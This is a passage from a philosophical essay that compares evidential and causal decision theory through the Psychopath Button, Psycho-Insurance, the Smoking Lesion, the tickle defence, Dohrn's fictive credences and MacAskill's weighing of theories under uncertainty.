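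But the 0.002 figure is small partly because Paul does not expect to press. Someone who has decided not to go swimming is nearly certain she won't enjoy a swim today, but that is no reason to think she wouldn't enjoy one. To rule out this explanation, Noonan has to look at the chance of the good outcome given that Paul presses, which is 0.05. This is EDT's standard again, so the defence explains why an evidentialist should accept premise 2 but gives a causalist little reason to accept it beyond the intuition that Paul should not press.

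The two halves of Noonan's case are also in some tension. The more he stresses that the argument for two boxes does not apply to pressing, the more natural it is to think that a two-boxer can refrain from pressing. He needs the detour through B to block this thought, and that detour relies partly on a comparison between B and Z that does not rest on dominance. The button can count against causalism by this route, but its weight depends on how confident we are in that comparison on the full menu and in Egan's verdict.

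### Adding a bet to the button

In chapter 8 of his book, Ahmed returns to buttons for a different purpose. His Psycho-Insurance problem adds a second decision, so that causal dominance applies and rules out what CDT recommends. Schwarz sets out the payoffs in *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)*.

A predictor that is right more than 75% of the time has forecast whether you will press a button. Pressing costs you $1 if the predictor expected you to press and wins you $1 if it did not. Refraining pays nothing. After you choose, but before you learn the forecast, you may bet that it was accurate. The bet wins $0.50 if the forecast was right and loses $1.50 if it was wrong.

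| | Predictor expected pressing | Predictor expected refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press and don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Refrain and bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Refrain and don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Whatever you did at the first stage, the bet is worth 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.1 × 1.50, or $0.30, so under CDT you should take it. If you foresee at the first stage that you will bet, you know that pressing will lose you $0.50 for certain. Refraining is worth 0.50 − 2c, where c is your credence that the predictor expected you to press, so it is better than pressing whenever c is below a half. A causalist who starts out fairly confident that the predictor expected her to refrain will therefore refrain and then bet.

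But pressing without betting pays $0.50 more than this in either column. Causalists who recommend two boxes do so because that pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, and they seem to have ignored the same consideration here. Ahmed adds that if c starts above a half, CDT tells you to press and then bet, for a guaranteed loss of $0.50 that you could have avoided by doing nothing at either stage. Schwarz replies to this last point that c should not stay where it started. He says you can reach a better, stable outcome by settling on refraining and becoming confident that the predictor foresaw it. He thinks CDT should lead you to that outcome, though a version that permitted any stable outcome might still allow the loss.

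EDT also recommends refraining and betting, which it values at $0.30, compared with −$0.80 for pressing without betting. The same complaint does not apply to EDT, because an evidentialist does not accept causal dominance. On Ahmed's view, dominance reasoning applies only when the states are evidentially independent of the options, and your choice about the button is evidence about the forecast. Ahmed thinks refraining and betting is the right thing to do, so his objection is only that the causalist chooses against her own principle.

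Weirich replies that CDT can accept dominance for single choices and reject it for sequences of them. At the first stage you directly control only whether you press, not whether you bet, and you know that you will have good reason to bet when the time comes. On this view a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational. Weirich thinks this is especially reasonable when the earlier choice is evidence about the states that determine what both choices will bring. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz gives a related reason for caution about plans. A plan may have the highest CDT value only for somebody who believes she won't choose it. Pressing without betting, for example, looks best to a person who expects to refrain, but anyone who settled on it should expect to lose money.

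The reply is consistent, but it makes causal dominance somewhat less compelling. The principle is appealing partly because it seems wrong to knowingly pass up extra money that is there whatever the predictor did, and it is not obvious why this should matter less when collecting the money takes two steps. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also describes a case in which CDT loses money in expectation in a single choice, where a defence that concerns only sequences would not help.

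Evidentialists also have trouble with sequences of choices. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a multi-stage problem in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that for almost any two theories there are cases favouring each. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind recent charges of inconsistency over time imply that every decision theory satisfying two attractive postulates is inconsistent in this way. If so, a causalist can admit that Psycho-Insurance is awkward for her without thinking that adopting EDT would avoid such problems.

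## Whether evidential decision theory can be right about both the button and the smoking lesion

If Paul should not press the button, CDT has a problem, but this favors EDT only if EDT does not get other cases just as badly wrong. Egan thinks it does, and his paper opens with one such case, the Smoking Lesion. He concludes that both theories fail and that he has no replacement for them.

### Susan's cigarette

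Susan is deciding whether to smoke. Smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people, but she knows that smoking doesn't cause it. A lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Egan finds it clear that she should smoke.

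*Egan and Agents*, by Daniel Dohrn, gives figures for a parallel case in which a man's taste for chocolate and his migraines have a common cause. We can use the same figures for Susan. Susan values cancer at −100 and smoking at 1. For simplicity, suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.25 overall, 0.9 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't.

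EDT then values smoking at 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × 1, or −89, and not smoking at 0.2 × (−100), or −20. CDT uses a probability of 0.25 for both acts, which gives −24 for smoking and −25 for not smoking. So CDT recommends smoking by a margin of 1, while EDT recommends against it by a margin of 69, although not smoking would do nothing to prevent cancer.

Egan argues that CDT succeeds with Susan and fails with Paul for the same reason, because it leaves out what the act would indicate. Leaving this out seems right for Susan, since the lesion will have the same effect on her health whatever she does, but wrong for Paul, since whether he is a psychopath determines what pressing the button would do to him. EDT counts this evidence in both cases, so an evidentialist who wants to appeal to the button needs some reason to think that EDT permits Susan to smoke.

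### The tickle defence

The usual reason is the tickle defence, which Ahmed presents in chapter 4 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. It starts by asking how a lesion could make people smoke. Presumably it does not seize control of their hands. Ahmed thinks it more plausible that the lesion makes them want to smoke, much as addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system. In that case Susan can notice the craving, or "tickle", before she decides anything. His argument has two premises:

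1. The lesion leads to smoking only through its effects on the desires and beliefs that Susan has before she decides.
2. Susan knows enough about those desires and beliefs that her act would tell her nothing more about them.
3. So her act tells her nothing more about whether she has the lesion.

An invented population of 1,000 people shows how this works.

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion |
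|---|---|---|
| Crave cigarettes and smoke | 360 | 90 |
| Crave cigarettes but don't smoke | 40 | 10 |
| No craving but smoke | 10 | 40 |
| No craving and don't smoke | 90 | 360 |

The lesion is present in 74% of the smokers and only 26% of the non-smokers, so smoking is strong evidence of the lesion if you don't know whether someone has the craving. But among people with the craving, 80% have the lesion whether they smoke (360 of 450) or not (40 of 50). The craving therefore screens off the smoking, which means that once you know about the craving, the smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion. If Susan knows that she has the craving, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 whether or not she smokes. EDT then values smoking at −79 and not smoking at −80, so it recommends smoking by the same margin as CDT.

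The philosopher Ellery Eells developed an earlier version of the defence. Khan (2023) sets out Eells's proof in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the hidden cause, A the act, and T a full description of the agent's desires and beliefs, which philosophers call a metatickle. If the cause works only through what T describes, then P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & ¬C). An agent who is certain of T can drop it from both sides, leaving P(A | C) = P(A | ¬C). Since probabilistic independence is symmetrical, P(C | A) = P(C | ¬A), so the act is no evidence of the cause.

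Eells also had to rule out a cause that changes the agent's decision rule. He argued that she will think her training and general make-up influence how she reasons far more than such a cause does. He applied the defence to Newcomb's problem too, so his evidentialist takes both boxes. Ahmed uses it more selectively. For example, he thinks that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma one player's choice is evidence of the other's because they may reason alike, and that a player's knowledge of her own desires does not remove that evidence.

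### The same defence applied to Paul

Suppose that psychopathy works like the lesion, by affecting what people want. Paul knows how much he wants a world without psychopaths and how little he minds killing to get one. Once he has taken this into account, his credence r that he is a psychopath is the same whether or not he presses. EDT and CDT then both value pressing at 10 − 100r, which accounts for the risk that he is a psychopath and pressing would kill him. Both therefore recommend pressing if r is below 0.1 and refraining if it is above.

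If wanting to press is nearly as bad a sign as pressing, r might be 0.5. Pressing is then worth −40, and a causalist will refrain too. If r stays at 0.05, pressing is worth 5, and an evidentialist should press. EDT has no advantage in either case, and in the second it recommends the act it was supposed to be right to forbid. The second case is also a problem for Noonan's argument against taking both boxes, which assumes that pressing is irrational.

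The tickle defence differs from Joyce's reply on behalf of CDT. Joyce uses evidence from Paul's inclinations, which change as he deliberates, and pressing remains a strong sign of psychopathy. The tickle defence uses desires that Paul can know about from the start, and it removes the evidence of psychopathy that pressing would otherwise provide.

An evidentialist may appeal to Egan's stipulation that Paul is confident only a psychopath would press, but Egan also stipulates that Susan's credence in cancer is much higher given that she smokes. If both stipulations stand, EDT is right about Paul and wrong about Susan. If what Paul and Susan know about themselves overrides both stipulations, EDT is right about Susan but has no advantage over CDT in Paul's case.

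*Egan and Agents* raises the same difficulty for Huw Price's related defence. Suppose Susan gives up the cigarette only to avoid bad news about the lesion. Most non-smokers had some other reason, such as never wanting to smoke, so she can't use statistics about them to judge how likely she is to have the lesion. Price concludes that she should ignore the correlation and smoke. Dohrn points out that Paul, too, would refrain to avoid bad news. By the same argument, he should ignore the link between pressing and psychopathy and press the button.

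Dohrn tries to repair the defence by noting that Price's argument undermines only the agent's credence that they have the lesion or are a psychopath given that they abstain. Susan needs that credence to compare her options, but Paul doesn't, because he will survive if he refrains, whether or not he is a psychopath. He can therefore still use his high credence that he is a psychopath given that he presses. The cases do differ in this way, but Dohrn also says that psychopathy would explain why Paul values what pressing brings about. If so, Paul can notice what he values before he acts, and should already have become more suspicious of himself. Pressing gives him much more evidence only if it reveals something he could not have learned by examining his desires.

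### When self-knowledge is incomplete

Introspection may remove only some of the evidence. Suppose that after introspection Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.06, and his credence given that he presses is 0.12. (These figures are consistent if he is 25% likely to press and his credence given that he refrains is 0.04.) Pressing is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 on CDT and 10 − 12 = −2 on EDT. The theories still disagree, so the tickle defence has to remove a good deal of the evidence before the case stops supporting EDT over CDT.

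However, the disagreement is now slight. EDT originally valued pressing at −85, which fitted the feeling that pressing would be a terrible mistake much better than −2 does. If the credence conditional on pressing were 0.09 instead of 0.12, EDT would recommend pressing.

The leftover evidence is also a bigger problem for EDT in Susan's case. On her payoffs, EDT puts smoking ahead by 1 − 100d, where d is her credence in the lesion given that she smokes minus her credence given that she doesn't, so it forbids smoking if d exceeds 0.01. The corresponding difference for Paul is 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.08, and with that much leftover evidence EDT would put smoking behind by 7. If smoking were worth 10 to Susan, EDT would favor it by 2. So the same degree of self-knowledge can give the popular verdict in both cases, but only with suitable payoffs, and Egan's description requires only that Susan prefer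 smoking, however slightly.

### What each case has to stipulate

A more principled evidentialist could say that the first premise of the tickle defence is true of the lesion and false of psychopathy. Psychopathy may affect how people decide as well as what they want. A psychopath might act on impulse, or go ahead despite a thought that would have stopped someone else with the same desires. Paul could then learn something about himself from pressing that he had not learned from his desires. This position is consistent, because the tickle defence is a claim about how a particular cause works and need not hold for every cause.

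The two cases then need different stipulations. Susan must believe that the lesion affects smoking only through desires and beliefs that she already knows about. Paul must believe that psychopathy also affects pressing by another route, that this route is strong enough to raise his credence from below 0.1 to well above it, and that he cannot detect its influence before he acts. Egan's short descriptions don't specify any of this.

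The last stipulation about Paul is hard to reconcile with ideal rationality. If he knows that he will apply EDT correctly to desires he knows about, he already knows how he decides. Eells's reason for thinking that a lesion would not change Susan's decision rule then applies to him too. The evidentialist can answer that Paul is an ordinary person who may not reason the way he thinks he does, but the same could be true of Susan.

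A critic can also change the lesion case to match the button case. The lesion might impair deliberation, making people who have it quicker to accept arguments for smoking, and Susan might be unable to detect the impairment until she has chosen. The tickle defence would then no longer apply, and EDT would forbid her to smoke even though abstaining would still do nothing to prevent cancer. Evidentialists might accept this verdict and defend it as they defend taking one box, but they would then be answering the charge of managing the news with something other than the tickle defence. Stipulating the details of the cases differently can therefore give evidentialists the verdicts most people want about Susan and Paul, but it does not answer the causalist's general objection.

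### Gaining self-knowledge by deliberating

Eells assumed that the agent has access to a full description of her desires and beliefs. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger tries to show how she could get the knowledge she needs by deliberating. He builds on Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation, which is similar to the kind in Joyce's reply. In Huttegger's version, deliberation can also break the correlation between acts and states, so that the evidentialist ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

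Khan doubts that this reconciles EDT and CDT in unstable decisions. Khan's example is a version of Death in Damascus with a small penalty for fleeing to Aleppo. An evidentialist who doesn't deliberate in this way stays in Damascus, since Death will probably find her in either city and fleeing adds the penalty. A causalist who deliberates ends up slightly less than half inclined to flee. Khan proves that in Newcomb's problem a deliberating evidentialist reaches the same conclusion however the correlation disappears, but in Death in Damascus her conclusion depends on how it disappears. On one plausible specification, she reaches no definite answer. She matches the causalist only under further assumptions that Khan considers questionable.

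In the button case, EDT's verdict depends on where Paul's credences meet. His credence that he is a psychopath starts at 0.95 given pressing and 0.0125 given refraining. If these meet halfway as he learns about himself, at about 0.48, EDT values pressing at about −38 and he refrains. If they meet at 0.05, EDT values pressing at 5 and he presses. In Susan's case it doesn't matter where they meet, because smoking is better by 1 at any shared credence. An evidentialist can therefore say that self-knowledge leads Susan to smoke without saying how Susan acquired it, but can't say what it leads Paul to do without knowing how he acquired it.

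### Dohrn's test for misleading evidence

Dohrn's own proposal is to keep the stipulations and change EDT. He asks the agent to consider a feature of the world that matters to her and that her acts are evidence about but her choice cannot affect. She supposes first that the feature is present and then that it is absent, and checks whether EDT would mislead her.

If Susan has the lesion, EDT makes not smoking look too good, because it evaluates that option as if she probably didn't have the lesion. If she doesn't have it, EDT makes smoking look too bad. She can tell in advance that EDT will mislead her either way. Paul can't tell this in advance, because EDT overstates the danger of pressing only if he isn't a psychopath. If he is one, EDT correctly implies that pressing would kill him and refraining would not.

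Where EDT fails the test, Dohrn replaces the conditional credences with "fictive" ones, which must be the same for every act and which the agent uses only for that decision. By default, he uses the simple average of the conditional credences. Susan's average is 0.55, so smoking is worth −54 and not smoking −55, and she smokes. The rule also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Paul needs fictive credences only if he dislikes being a psychopath for its own sake, since refraining would then make him feel better about something it cannot change. His average is about 0.48, which makes pressing worth about 38 less than refraining, so he still refrains.

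The main objection is that nothing determines what the fictive credences should be. Once they are equal for every act, EDT's formula is just CDT's formula with a different number in place of the agent's overall credence. That number determines whether Paul should press the button. If it is his actual credence of 0.05, pressing comes out better, which is partly why Dohrn rejects that number. Dohrn also allows Paul to go as high as 0.95 out of caution, and leaves open whether rationality requires any particular number.

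Another defect of the simple average is that it depends on how we count the options. Suppose Paul can refrain in ten different ways, say by sitting down in any of ten chairs. There are now eleven options, and the average falls to (0.95 + 10 × 0.0125) ÷ 11, or about 0.098. Pressing comes out ahead by about 0.2, even though the chairs are irrelevant to his problem. Weighting each option by how likely he is to choose it would remove this defect, but the average would then equal his overall credence of 0.05, and pressing would still come out ahead.

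Even if Dohrn found a better rule, it would not support evidentialism. To apply his test, an agent would have to consider which features her act can affect, and therefore what it causes. Dohrn accepts that the test borrows from CDT.

### MacAskill's weighing of the theories

MacAskill leaves both theories as they are and weighs them by credence and by stakes, meaning how much you would lose by choosing wrongly if a given theory were correct. He thinks this explains our intuitions about both Susan and Paul. He imagines that Susan would accept up to about a 10% chance of joining the group at high risk of cancer in order to smoke, so the stakes are about 10 times as high for EDT as for CDT. She should then smoke unless her credence in EDT exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. He doubts that Paul would accept even a 1% chance of death to be rid of all psychopaths. The ratio of stakes is then more than 99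 to 1, and Paul should not press the button if his credence in EDT is above 1%. Anyone whose credence in EDT is between 1% and 9% will reach the popular verdict in both cases.

MacAskill supports this by changing the stakes. In one variant, the lesion makes people burst into flames on their 35th birthday, and Susan has only a passing whim to smoke. He thinks she clearly shouldn't. In another, Paul has a few hours to live and the button would also kill the infant Hitler. MacAskill thinks Paul should press it.

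If he is right, the button is weak evidence for EDT, because even a very small credence in EDT may produce a strong intuition against pressing. A fairer test would make the stakes equal, as in a Newcomb problem where the opaque box may hold $20 and the transparent box holds $10. MacAskill, who once considered himself a committed one-boxer, reports almost no inclination to take one box in that problem. He also describes a case where acts are evidence about which decision theory is true. In that case, weighing the theories evidentially predictably does worse than weighing them causally.

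The objection MacAskill takes most seriously is a regress. Someone unsure about decision theories should also be unsure about the rule for weighing them, and so seems to need a further rule, and so on. He replies that any decision theory takes account of some kinds of uncertainty and ignores others, and that rules at higher levels usually agree, though he concedes that they don't always. In one of his examples, the recommended act alternates forever as the levels go up, and he accepts that in such a case there is no fact about which act is most rational.

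A more direct problem for his account of these two cases is that it depends on how readers imagine the stakes. On the figures used here, EDT opposes smoking by 69 and CDT favours it by 1, while EDT opposes pressing the button by 85 and CDT favours it by 5. The ratio is therefore more lopsided for the lesion (69 to 1) than for the button (17 to 1). Somebody with a 3% credence in EDT would refuse the cigarette and press the button, the reverse of both popular verdicts. MacAskill can say that his estimates are closer to what readers have in mind, and they may be, but Egan doesn't give them in his descriptions of the cases.

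Giving weight to both theories also need not favour doing what CDT recommends. MacAskill and colleagues (2021) argue in *The evidentialist's wager* that an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is right should follow EDT even if she has much more credence in CDT, because there are other people whose decisions are correlated with hers, and this raises the stakes on EDT's side. This is compatible with the earlier argument, which concerns how much our intuitions support each theory. A person could think the button provides almost no evidence for EDT and still act on EDT when the stakes are high enough.
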